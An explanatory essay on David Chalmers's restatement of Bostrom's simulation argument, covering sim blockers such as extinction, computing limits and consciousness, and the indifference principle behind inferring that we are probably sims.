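# Sim blockers: David Chalmers's restatement of the simulation argument

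## From Bostrom's three options to Chalmers's restated argument

The simulation argument uses probability to reason about whether our world is a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the argument its best-known form in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* He argues that a technically advanced civilization could run a huge number of detailed simulations of people like its own ancestors. If such civilizations are at all common and do run these simulations, then simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and anyone with a life like ours should suspect that they are simulated. The philosopher David Chalmers (2022) rebuilt the argument in *Reality+*. He accepts most of Bostrom's reasoning, but he thinks that Bostrom counts the wrong beings, leaves out several ways of escaping the conclusion, and words the argument so that the conclusion does not quite follow.

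The simulation argument is different from the simulation hypothesis, which Chalmers defines in *The Simulation Hypothesis* as the hypothesis that we are living in a lifelong computer simulation. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, because the argument concludes only that at least one of several possibilities is true, and the hypothesis is one of them. The argument also differs from older sceptical puzzles about evil demons and brains in vats, which start from the mere possibility that we are mistaken about everything. Bostrom starts by trusting our physics and computer science, and argues that they give us a specific reason to change our minds about where we are.

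Someone is "in" a simulation when their sensory inputs come from it and their actions affect it, wherever their brain is. In Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an extract from the book, Chalmers gives the example of Neo in *The Matrix*, who is in the simulation until he wakes up, even though his body lies in a pod in an unsimulated world. Chalmers calls a being inside a simulated world a sim and a being in an unsimulated one a nonsim. Neo is a biosim, a biological being whose senses get their input from a simulation. A pure sim is itself simulated, brain included. The argument mostly concerns pure sims because they are probably much easier to make in large numbers, as Chalmers (2024) notes in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. Each biosim needs a living brain that someone has to connect to the simulation.

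Chalmers also defends simulation realism, the thesis that if we are in a simulation, the tables and chairs around us are still real (they are digital objects) and most of our beliefs are true. He tries to make the simulation argument without assuming simulation realism.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom begins with two assumptions. One is substrate-independence, the thesis that a mind can run on material other than biological tissue. He needs only a fairly weak version of it, that a computer would be conscious if it replicated the computational structure of a human brain in enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses. He acknowledges that some people reject the thesis, but takes it as given.

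The other assumption concerns computing power. Bostrom defines an "ancestor simulation" as a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, and estimates that running one would take very roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, enough to run a million ancestor simulations every second even at the upper estimate. He calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and material constraints allow, including such computers.

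The formula then uses three quantities:

- $f_P$ is the fraction of all human-level technological civilizations that survive to become posthuman.
- $\bar{N}$ is the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilization runs.
- $\bar{H}$ is the average number of individuals who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.

Each ancestor simulation contains, on average, $\bar{H}$ simulated people. So the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

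$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\,\bar{N}\,\bar{H}}{f_P\,\bar{N}\,\bar{H} + \bar{H}}$$

$\bar{H}$ cancels. Bostrom also splits $\bar{N}$ into two factors: $f_I$, the share of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations (or have at least some members with both the wish and the means), and $N_I$, the average number that those interested civilizations run. That gives

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\,f_I\,N_I}{f_P\,f_I\,N_I + 1}$$

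The product $f_P f_I N_I$ is the number of simulated histories for every original history, and the 1 in the denominator is the original.

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those is interested in simulating its ancestors, and that each interested civilization runs a million simulations. Then $f_P = f_I = 0.01$ and $N_I = 1{,}000{,}000$. Their product is 100, so $f_{sim}$ is 100/101, or about 99 percent, despite the two pessimistic guesses. With $N_I$ still at a million, $f_{sim}$ would fall to a half only if $f_P$ and $f_I$ multiplied to one in a million, for example if each were one in a thousand. A million simulations is also a small number here, since on Bostrom's estimates one planet-sized computer could run them in about a second.

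Since $N_I$ is so large, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. $f_P$ is close to zero: almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
2. $f_I$ is close to zero: almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. $f_{sim}$ is close to one: almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He then adds a principle of indifference, which is roughly that if we know what fraction of beings with experiences like ours are sims, our credence (degree of confidence) that we are sims should equal that fraction. If the third option is true, we should then be almost certain that we are sims.

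The step that cancels $\bar{H}$ contains a mistake, which Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) found and repaired in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. If civilizations that never run simulations have vastly more people before their posthuman stage than civilizations that do, most people can be unsimulated even though all three options are false. The repair is either to assume that these populations do not differ by an astronomical factor or to count only people at our own point in history. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* disputes both versions.

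### Whom the formula leaves out

Chalmers raises different objections in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. Bostrom's $f_{sim}$ is meant to be a fraction of *all* observers with human-type experiences. Deriving it from his three quantities requires assuming that these observers are exactly the members of civilizations that have not yet become posthuman, plus the inhabitants of complete simulations of those civilizations. Chalmers doubts several parts of this assumption.

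Chalmers regards some of his doubts as minor. People in the distant past may not have had experiences much like ours, and neither may people some way into the future. Many simulations would probably cover a smaller group than a civilization's whole history. He thinks these two problems shift the figures by perhaps a couple of orders of magnitude, so the argument still works if it starts with enough margin. The example above doesn't have enough, because dividing its 100 simulated histories by a hundred lowers $f_{sim}$ to a half. With $N_I$ as large as Bostrom expects, the same correction would barely change $f_{sim}$.

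Bostrom also restricts the argument to ancestor simulations, but a simulator might create people with experiences like ours without simulating its own past. Chalmers imagines scientists who run whole universes from the Big Bang onward, with small variations, to see how often life or intelligence develops. Bostrom says in the FAQ that the method is more solid for ancestor simulations, since it is unclear whether a principle of indifference applies across very different observers. That is a reasonable worry about observers in general, but it doesn't justify excluding beings in other kinds of simulation whose experiences *are* like ours. Including them can only raise $f_{sim}$, so here Chalmers's correction makes the argument stronger.

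Infinite populations cause a separate problem, because a fraction of infinitely many people has no defined value. Bostrom proposes taking a sphere around some point, measuring the fraction inside it, and finding the value the fraction approaches as the sphere grows. Chalmers thinks something like this might work.

The omissions Chalmers takes most seriously are of unsimulated beings. An advanced civilization might build robots that live in the ordinary physical world and have experiences much like ours. It might also reenact human history with biological people on terraformed planets. These beings are not sims, and the denominator of Bostrom's formula leaves them out. The earlier example had 100 simulated people for every original person. If there are also 400 robots and later humans with experiences like ours for every original person, the sims are only 100 out of 501, about 20 percent.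 All three of Bostrom's options could then be false, because civilizations could survive and enough of them could run simulations while most people like us are unsimulated. Ruling this out requires a further premise, that sims greatly outnumber nonsims of every kind. Chalmers thinks considerations about physical resources give this premise some support, but that it remains a substantive claim someone could reasonably deny.

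### Assumptions and options

Chalmers also finds Bostrom's division between assumptions and options "fairly arbitrary", particularly where an assumption is as open to dispute as substrate-independence. Bostrom's conclusion includes the options that civilizations die out or lose interest. But he assumes at the start that a simulated brain would be conscious and that there will be enough computing power, so his conclusion omits the possibility that either assumption is false.

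It makes no logical difference whether a claim is treated as an assumption or its negation is listed as an option. If P together with some other premises entails "X or Y", then those premises alone entail "not-P, or X, or Y". Bostrom is entitled to argue from assumptions, and he labels substrate-independence as one. But a reader who wants to know how seriously to take the idea of being simulated would be wrong to divide all their credence among the three options, because some of it belongs to the chance that an assumption is false. A reader who gives substrate-independence a one-in-two chance has only half their credence to divide among Bostrom's three options, unless they also think there might be enough biosims for the argument to work without it.

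### The restated argument

Chalmers's remedy is to gather up everything that could stand in the way, including what Bostrom assumes to be absent, and give it one name. His preferred version, as Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, lays it out, has two premises:

1. If there are no sim blockers, then most humanlike beings are sims.
2. If most humanlike beings are sims, then we are probably sims.
3. So if there are no sim blockers, then we are probably sims.

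A *humanlike* being is, roughly, one with the same sorts of conscious experience that we have. It may be simulated or unsimulated, and a robot can qualify. It need not be a copy of an actual person or live in a replica of anyone's history. In the appendices, Chalmers adds that the being's experiences must be broadly like mine and share all their major "sim signs" and "nonsim signs", which are features of experience that are evidence for and against being a sim. Suppose most sims lived in crude, tiny worlds with visible edges. Their number would not be evidence about whether we are sims, since we can see that our world is not like that. Under Chalmers's definition those sims are not humanlike, so they are excluded from the count before premise 2 is applied.

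A *sim blocker* is anything that prevents the creation of many more humanlike beings in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones. Because the definition is comparative, a universe could contain a trillion humanlike sims and still contain a sim blocker, provided that something kept the nonsims about as numerous. The definition therefore covers the robots and terraformed planets. A universal decision not to make sims would also be a blocker, just as a law of nature that prevented them would be. The main candidates in the *Précis* are that nonsims die out first or choose not to make sims, that intelligent or conscious sims are impossible, that simulators avoid making conscious ones, and that sims need too much computing power.

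Because "sim blocker" is defined so broadly, premise 1 is close to true by definition and carries very little information. If nothing prevents humanlike sims from far outnumbering humanlike nonsims, and even a lack of interest counts as prevention, then the sims will far outnumber the nonsims. Bostrom's corresponding step rests instead on estimates of operations per second. In Chalmers's version, those estimates serve as evidence against one particular blocker, so a critic who rejects them has a reason to believe in that blocker but has not refuted the argument. The controversy is now over how likely the blockers are and over premise 2, which depends on a principle of indifference that some philosophers reject.

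Chalmers's argument is also impersonal, since premise 1 is about humanlike beings wherever they may be. Bostrom sometimes suggests a first-person version, especially at the end of his paper, where he says that our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation unless we are in one now. A first-person argument would claim that, absent blockers, *we* will create many sims, and infer that we are probably sims ourselves. The impersonal version avoids this inference, which is harder to defend because a person who creates many sims seems to know that he or she is not one of them.

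### What follows from the premises

Chalmers restates Bostrom's conclusion in his own terms as "either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims", then points out that, strictly speaking, it doesn't follow from Bostrom's premises.

Let A be "there are sim blockers", B "most humanlike beings are sims", and C "we are sims". Bostrom has argued for "A or B", and that C is very likely *given* B. It doesn't follow that "A, or C is very likely", because B may itself be unlikely, in which case the high probability of C given B gives little support to C.

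Take someone whose credence in sim blockers is 0.75. That leaves 0.25 for there being none, and suppose that, given no blockers, this person's credence in being a sim is 0.99. Their credence in "there are blockers or we are sims" is then

$$0.75 + (0.25 \times 0.99) = 0.9975$$

Their credence in "we are sims" alone is 0.2475 plus the small amount they assign to being one of the few sims in a universe with blockers, so it may well be only about 0.25. Now suppose that, unknown to this person, there are no sim blockers. Then "there are sim blockers" is false, and so is "this person should be confident of being a sim", since their evidence supports a credence of about 0.25. Both halves of the tempting conclusion are false, even though nothing is wrong with the premises.

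High confidence in the whole disjunction "A or C" does follow. The disjunction fails only if B is true and C is false, which is improbable when C is very likely given B. Chalmers says that a high credence in C given not-A follows too. This requires a small assumption he doesn't state, that A and B exclude each other, so that "no blockers" and "most humanlike beings are sims" are true in the same cases. His definition of a sim blocker more or less guarantees this, because sims do not greatly outnumber nonsims in a universe with a blocker.

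Chalmers's objection applies to only some of Bostrom's wordings of the third option. The abstract of the 2003 paper says that we are "almost certainly" living in a simulation, and the 2025 FAQ repeats this wording, which is open to the objection. In the formal part of the paper and again in its last section, the third option is that the *fraction* of simulated people is close to one. The objection does not apply to this version because it is a claim about the world, like the other two options. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) makes much the same point: someone who gives a one-third credence to the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people being high can consistently have a one-third credence in being simulated. Thomas says that, strictly speaking, Bostrom never argued that we are more likely simulated than not.

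Chalmers is not always careful about this himself. In his 2024 reply to critics, Chalmers gives his own conclusion as "Either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims", which is the very form he faults in Bostrom. The line "if there are no sim blockers, then we are probably sims" invites the same misreading, and has to mean that our credence in being sims is high *on the supposition* that there are no blockers. The formulation he prefers in the appendices avoids the trouble. We should be highly confident that one of these is true:

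1. We are sims.
2. Humanlike sims are impossible.
3. Humanlike sims are possible, but few humanlike nonsims will create them.

The confidence here applies to the list as a whole. Two of Bostrom's options, extinction and lack of interest, fall under the third item, and the denial of substrate-independence falls under the second (at least for pure sims). But the list, read literally, misses a case. If many nonsims create sims but create even more robots, the second and third items are both false and we may still not be sims. The simpler formula "we are sims or there are sim blockers" covers that case.

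Someone can be highly confident in the disjunction and hold almost any view about whether we are sims. The table uses the 0.99 from the example and is based on the simplifying assumption that nobody is a sim if there are blockers.

| Credence in sim blockers | Credence in "we are sims" | Credence in "blockers or sims" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7425 | 0.9925 |
| 0.75 | 0.2475 | 0.9975 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.9999 |

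The disjunction is most secure in the bottom row, where the simulation hypothesis has a probability below one percent. A philosopher who is nearly certain that no simulation could be conscious can therefore fully accept Chalmers's conclusion and still give almost no credence to being a pure sim.

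## The sim blockers one by one

Chalmers's three-item conclusion divides the sim blockers into those that make humanlike sims impossible and those that mean few nonsims will create them. A law of nature that rules out sims applies to every civilization, whereas extinction or a decision not to create sims has to occur separately in nearly all of them. The table covers the six blockers that Chalmers lists in the *Précis* and two more from the *Online Appendices for Reality+*.

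| Blocker | Class | Bostrom's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent sims are impossible | Impossible | Neither an option nor a stated assumption |
| Conscious sims are impossible | Impossible | Assumed false (substrate-independence) |
| Sims need too much computer power | Either, depending on the cost | Assumed false |
| Nonsims die first | Possible, but few created | Option |
| Nonsims choose not to make sims | Possible, but few created | Option |
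| Simulators avoid making conscious sims | Possible, but few created | Not a separate option, though he discusses ethical bans |
| More nonsims than sims will be created | Strictly neither | Absent |
| We are alone | Possible, but few created | Absent as a separate case |

### Intelligence and uncomputable physics

A brain is a physical system. If a computer can calculate what each part of it does, the simulated brain will produce the same behaviour as the original. A simulated person who talks, plans and does mathematics as we do is intelligent by any ordinary standard, so intelligent sims are impossible only if human behaviour depends on something no computer can calculate.

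The physicists Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that our universe cannot be a simulation. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, which is a list of axioms plus mechanical rules for deriving theorems. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They take some of these truths to be physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. On their view, a complete theory would therefore need a non-algorithmic source of truths, which no simulation could provide because every simulation runs an algorithm.

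Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that this confuses proving things about a system with running it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. But a computer can run any pattern step by step, because the next step never depends on the answer to that question. To show that nobody could simulate our universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next step does depend on an undecidable question, and nobody has found one. Redden wrote the comment as a personal project, but his point is correct and removes the main support for their conclusion.

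An uncomputable black hole would prevent humanlike sims only if brains relied on the same kind of physics. Faizal and colleagues appeal to a view of this sort, the Lucas–Penrose argument, according to which human mathematicians can grasp truths that no algorithm can derive. If that were right, intelligent sims would be impossible whether or not black holes are computable. The usual objection is that mathematicians can see that a system's unprovable sentence is true only if they know the system is consistent, and it is doubtful that people could know this about a system complex enough to describe their own reasoning.

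### Consciousness

Chalmers argues for substrate-independence, which Bostrom assumes. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a conscious person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to their neighbours just as the originals did. The overall pattern of activity stays the same, so the person talks and acts as before. If consciousness required living cells, it would disappear at some point during the replacement. It might vanish abruptly when a single neuron is replaced, which is hard to believe. Or it might fade while the person still sincerely reports that colours are as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that experience and judgement would separate in this way, and concludes that consciousness probably doesn't depend on the low-level processes that the surgeons changed.

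In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) denies that the person's behaviour would stay the same. Neurons send each other discrete electrical spikes, but brains also show large-scale oscillations, in which ions move rhythmically across cell membranes without setting off a spike. Godfrey-Smith follows the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen in thinking that the spikes and the oscillations affect each other, so that a neuron contributes to a different group of cells if it fires slightly later. Artificial parts would disturb these details. The early replacements might shift a hand movement by a millimetre, but the changes would add up, and then we would have no reason to assume that experience was unaffected. He says he would bet on this picture of the brain, but he doesn't claim to have proved that substrate-independence is false.

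Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes representing a process from having it. A computer that stores and quickly updates numbers for the strength of an oscillation represents the oscillation. In his view, that is no substitute for a physical version of the process, with the right relations between its parts.

Chalmers replies that brains are noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did, so the brain cannot rely on timing finer than its own noise, and a simulation needs to match the timing only to that precision. It also doesn't have to copy any actual person, since sims need only be humanlike. The replacement argument likewise needs only humanlike behaviour, without gross anomalies such as people announcing that their experiences are fading out. As for representation, Chalmers points out that the parts of a running computer really affect one another, so a simulation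 can have the same structural dynamics as a set of neurons at some level of abstraction. He thinks the real disagreement is about which level matters for consciousness. He expects surgeons to be able to replace neurons eventually, perhaps within decades, which would give us evidence on that question.

In his rejoinder in *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) says he never took the simulation hypothesis to require perfect copies of people. He was criticizing Chalmers's use of "perfect" simulation as a premise in arguments for substrate-independence. This is a fair account of his paper, but the point about noise repairs the premise, because an argument that needs only humanlike behaviour can tolerate a millisecond's delay.

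However, the repaired argument is about artificial neurons, and pure sims are software. An artificial neuron in someone's skull is a separate object that physically acts on its neighbours, while a simulated neuron is a set of stored values that a processor updates. Someone could believe that a brain made of artificial neurons is conscious and still deny that the software is. Integrated information theory leads to this kind of view because it ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical hardware. Findlay and colleagues, cited in Kanai and Ma's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), argue that on this theory a stored-program computer can simulate another system with full functional equivalence without sharing its experience.

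Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organization, then anything with that organization is conscious, even if we call it a simulation. The organization has to consist of states that affect what the machine does when something disturbs it. It isn't enough that an observer can interpret the machine's states as those of a brain. Their argument is a reply to the common remark that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. It doesn't refute Godfrey-Smith's view, because he ties consciousness to a physical process that software may lack.

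Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90 percent. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people with no claimed expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, so the survey is weak evidence about the views of philosophers or neuroscientists in general. Digital minds need not be humanlike, so the respondents may be less than 90 percent confident that humanlike sims could be conscious. The median probability that anyone will ever create digital minds was 73 percent.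 Respondents' reasons for doubt included catastrophes, regulation and a deliberate decision to abstain, which correspond to blockers in Chalmers's other class.

Biosims would escape the consciousness blocker, but they are hard to make in large numbers. Godfrey-Smith also doubts that a hot shower or a skateboard crash would be easy to simulate for them, because the sensations come from all over the body.

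### Computing power

Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole of human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, counting only the brains. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, by 30 million seconds a year, and by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. The low figure for the brain is scaled up from a piece of retinal tissue whose function researchers had already replicated on a computer, and the high one comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. The product is closer to 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, about ten times what he states. The difference hardly matters, because a planet-sized computer could still run a million such histories in about fifteen seconds.

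He leaves the environment out because he thinks simulators could fake most of it. They could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, simulate distant stars only in the detail we can observe, and add microscopic detail elsewhere only when someone is about to look. If a sim noticed a mistake, they could edit the sim's memory or rewind a few seconds and try again.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates the energy needed to simulate matter instead. He combines a limit on how much information a region of space can hold with the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Storing the visible universe at the finest scale would take about 10¹⁰⁹ ergs, but the universe contains only about 10⁷⁸. Storing the Earth at that scale would take roughly the energy released by converting an entire globular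 star cluster into energy, and each time step would take about the same amount again.

Vazza also considers a coarser Earth, with just enough detail to be consistent with the most energetic neutrinos detected passing through the planet. Storing this Earth takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but the simulation has to advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole computing at the physical limit would need more than a million years to simulate one second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't help, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

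Bostrom and Vazza estimate very different things. At one operation per bit per step, Vazza's coarse Earth requires about 4 × 10⁸² operations for every simulated second. Eight billion brains, at Bostrom's highest figure, require about 10²⁷. Nearly all of the difference comes from computing matter that nobody is observing. Simulism's newsletter post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* makes this objection to Vazza and quotes a line in Bostrom's FAQ that makes the same point. On this view, simulators don't have to track a neutrino through the Earth if they can produce the right reading at the detector. According to Simulism, Vazza answers that once people start doing experiments, keeping their experiences consistent would quickly take as much computation as simulating the planet, but he gives no calculation for this.

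Chalmers gives some reason to think that Vazza is partly right. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* suggest that a simple model may be enough for a bowl of ice that melts while nobody is watching, but not if someone records images for later analysis. A hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, and careful study of those traces might reveal that the simulators had used a simplified model. Simulators could take more shortcuts if they controlled which observations people make. Simulating a smaller place may not save much either. Chalmers says that a simulation of New York alone would still need a detailed model of San Francisco to give him detailed memories of a trip there.

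We therefore don't know how much computation a convincing environment would need, but Bostrom's argument allows for a large error. Even if the environment needed a billion times as much computation as all the brains, a planet-sized computer could still run the whole of human history in about four hours. This blocker would work only if shortcuts failed almost completely.

Vazza's limits apply only to simulators whose physics resembles ours. He generated a million imaginary universes with randomly altered physical constants, and in some of them a coarse simulation of Earth was feasible. This doesn't help the simulation argument very much, because our evidence that sims are feasible comes from our own physics. If our physics ruled them out, we could only speculate that they are feasible in another universe.

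Chalmers credits Fabien Besnard and Jonathan Birch with the related objection that if we are in a simulation, our observations about computing power may be misleading. He replies that if our evidence is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation, and if the evidence is not badly misleading, the original argument applies. The original argument still requires that no other blocker holds, and Chalmers keeps computing power on his list.

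### Extinction and choice

If sims are feasible, a blocker has to stop almost every civilization from making them. By Bostrom's formula, if only one civilization in a million ever runs simulations, it needs to simulate only about a million histories for sims to match nonsims in number. One planet-sized computer could do that in seconds. If it simulates a billion histories, sims outnumber nonsims by a thousand to one.

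Extinction is thus a hard blocker to defend, even for someone who is pessimistic about humanity. Unrelated accidents would be unlikely to wipe out 999,999 civilizations in a million, so there would have to be a common cause, such as a technology that nearly every civilization discovers before it can make sims and that almost none survives. Bostrom thinks the most natural cause would be a dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanobots that destroy all life on a planet.

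The choice not to create sims has to be just as uniform, both across civilizations and within each one. Even if most people in a civilization have no interest in simulations, a few may have both the interest and the resources to run them. Bostrom therefore says that virtually every advanced civilization must either lack such individuals or effectively prevent them from acting. He suggests possible reasons for a lack of interest: very advanced minds might learn nothing from simulating their ancestors, and might find it more efficient to get pleasure by stimulating their brains directly.

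Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone would have a good enough motive to simulate a world like ours. A research project could usually make do with simulating a small place over a short time, and running a world with as much suffering as ours for entertainment would be sadistic. He adds that the simulation argument is supposed to follow from our own picture of the world, so it is much weaker if someone has to say "who knows why they'd do it?" Chalmers answers that people already run simulations for science, engineering and prediction, and that scientists would also want to simulate universes with different laws if doing so took few resources. He also says that Godfrey-Smith is favouring one of the blockers included in the argument's conclusion, rather than rejecting that conclusion.

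Chalmers's example shows why someone might simulate universes, but not why many of those universes would contain humanlike beings. Research on human history or behaviour would be a more direct reason to simulate such beings. Godfrey-Smith adds that the harder sims are to make, the more committed simulators have to be. He is right, so the difficulty could stop most simulators even if sims were far from impossible to make.

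Ethics might also lead simulators to run human histories without conscious people. They would then need stand-ins that act like people but feel nothing, and Bostrom says it is not obvious that such beings are possible. They are especially hard to make if Chalmers is right about consciousness, because a simulation that reproduces the organization of a human brain would then be conscious. The simulators would have to produce human behaviour some other way or give up simulating people. As for a complete ban, Bostrom points out that creating a human race isn't clearly wrong, since we tend to think it good that ours exists. Even if every civilization came to think it wrong, each would also have to enforce the ban.

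### Fear of being switched off

Harris (2023), in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, offers a reason for every civilization to avoid making conscious sims. Anyone who makes them should expect some of them to make sims of their own, and so on. All these layers run on computers in the unsimulated world, which have finite resources, so a new layer will eventually overload them. Simulators at a lower level might also protect themselves by shutting down any simulation whose inhabitants begin to simulate. A civilization that can't tell whether it is simulated would therefore risk its own existence by making conscious sims, and Harris concludes that such civilizations are unlikely to do so. He takes the idea of this risk from the philosopher Preston Greene.

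Harris considers the objection that civilizations may be reckless, as humans are about climate change and nuclear weapons. He replies that those are collective problems in which each country benefits from actions that harm everyone, whereas each would-be simulator has a reason of its own to hold back. He also considers the possibility that computing will turn out to take very few resources. He says a civilization could discover this only about the world it sees, and if that world is simulated, the civilization would learn little about the computers running it.

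This is the sort of common cause that the choice blocker needs, but it would have to persuade almost everyone. If one civilization in a million is careless or judges the danger to be small, sims can still be in the majority. It is also hard to see how this fear could sustain near-universal abstention. If nearly every civilization abstains, almost nobody is a sim, and a civilization that realizes this has little reason to fear being switched off. Harris reports that Greene found the expected benefit of creating simulations to be unstable because of a dependence of this kind.

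### Robots, and being alone

The main reason to doubt that robots and later humans will outnumber sims is that sims may need far fewer resources. A planet-sized computer could run 10²⁵ minds at once, even on Bostrom's highest estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, while an inhabited planet might support some tens of billions of people or robots. One planet turned into a computer would then hold as many minds as hundreds of trillions of inhabited planets. But this comparison leaves out the computing power needed to simulate an environment, and it assumes that someone wants to use a planet this way.

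"We are alone" is the easiest of these blockers to satisfy without a common cause. On this hypothesis, we are the only humanlike nonsims, and we happen never to create humanlike sims. Suppose that each civilization has a one percent chance of ever making sims. If there are a million independent civilizations, about ten thousand will make them, but if there is only one, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody ever will. Only one population has to fail to make sims, whether because of extinction, a ban or lack of interest, so Chalmers finds this more plausible in advance than a failure shared by many civilizations.

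Chalmers describes the hypothesis in one place as our being alone in the galaxy and in another as our being alone in the universe. His premises cover humanlike beings everywhere, so being alone in the galaxy would not be enough to block the argument if civilizations in other galaxies make sims. The larger the universe, the less likely we are to be the only humanlike nonsims in it.

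## From "most beings like us are sims" to "we are probably sims"

Chalmers's second premise goes from a fact about a population to a degree of confidence about one of its members. Bostrom supports this step with an example from genetics. Suppose 60 percent of people carry a certain stretch of junk DNA that has no noticeable effects. Someone who knows this figure, and has no other relevant information, should be 60 percent confident of carrying it. Bostrom thinks we should reason the same way about being simulated, as long as we know of no relevant difference between the experiences of sims and nonsims.

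### The indifference principle

In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers states the rule for "me-like" beings, whose experiences are exactly the same as one's own. Anyone who is certain that a fraction x of these beings are sims should have credence x in being a sim:

$$Cr(\text{sim} \mid \text{fraction} = x) = x$$

Someone who is unsure of the fraction should use its expected value. For instance, if they think 0 and 0.9 are equally likely, their credence should be 0.45.

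Most people probably have no exact double. For them, the fraction of me-like beings who are sims is either 0 or 1, and the rule trivially says "if the one being with my experiences is a sim, then I am a sim". Premise 2 is about the much larger group of humanlike beings, who share our major sim signs and nonsim signs but otherwise live different lives. Chalmers connects the two groups by arguing that the *expected* fraction of sims is the same in both. If it weren't, some feature of our experience would be more common among sims or among nonsims. That feature would be a sim sign or a nonsim sign, and the definition of "humanlike" already accounts for those. If fame were far more common among sims, for example, it would be a sim sign, and a famous person would count only other famous beings as humanlike.

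Chalmers is sympathetic to the indifference principle, but he says he needs only a weak version of it, under which we should be indifferent among me-like beings unless we have a special reason to think we are one of them rather than another.

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), the philosopher Brian Weatherson shows that we can't always match our confidence that we have a property to the proportion of humanlike beings who have it. He imagines a woman who knows that more than 90 percent of humanlike beings are sims, and who stubbed her toe last night in circumstances that almost nobody else has shared. He calls humans who have had this experience and sims who haven't "sumans". Hardly anyone has had it, so nearly all sims are sumans, and more than 85 percent of humanlike beings are too. If the woman applies the rule to both properties, she will be at least 90 percent confident that she is a sim and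 at least 85 percent confident that she is a suman, so she must be at least 75 percent confident that she is both. But sims who are sumans never had the experience, so she must be at least 75 percent confident that it never happened to her, although she knows that it did.

This problem doesn't arise among me-like beings, because they have all had the experience and the sumans among them are just the humans. It returns when Chalmers moves to humanlike beings. He then has to treat the stubbed toe as strong evidence about being a suman but as no evidence about being a sim, and Weatherson asks what justifies the difference. Even if we have no reason to think the experience is likelier for humans than for sims, that doesn't give us a reason to think it equally likely. It is still very plausible that the toe is irrelevant to being a sim, but this is a judgement about how likely various lives were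 before we looked at our own, and we can't reach it just by counting sims. According to Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Bostrom accepts something similar in his reply to Weatherson, *The simulation argument* (2005), namely that the rule is reasonable only for credences we have not yet updated on our evidence.

### Dr. Evil

The philosopher Adam Elga gave indifference its best-known defence in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his story, Dr. Evil is on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. Earth's defenders, who never lie, tell him that they have made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, in a replica of his battlestation, and that they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be equally confident of being himself and of being the duplicate, and so should surrender. Chalmers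 retells the story with ten duplicates, which would make Dr. Evil ten times as likely to be a duplicate as the original.

Elga's principle applies only to beings in the same possible world whose states are subjectively indistinguishable. He calls it absurd to extend the principle across possible worlds, because we would then have to take seriously every imaginable brain in a vat with experiences like ours.

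Elga also tries to prove the principle. Experimenters duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, and should still have 10 percent credence in heads. It follows that if the experimenters had woken both men, each should have been equally confident of being Al and of being the duplicate.

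Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that the proof is circular. Whoever wakes up knows that heads goes with being Al, so his credence in heads depends on how likely he already thought it was that he is Al. If that credence is $a$ and the chance of heads is $p$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$Cr(\text{heads} \mid \text{only one wakes}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

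With $p = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the result is 0.1, as Elga says. With $a = 0.9$, it is 0.5. The credence stays at 10 percent only for someone who already accepts indifference. Azhar and colleagues still regard equal credences as a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either identity, and Chalmers's weak version requires only that.

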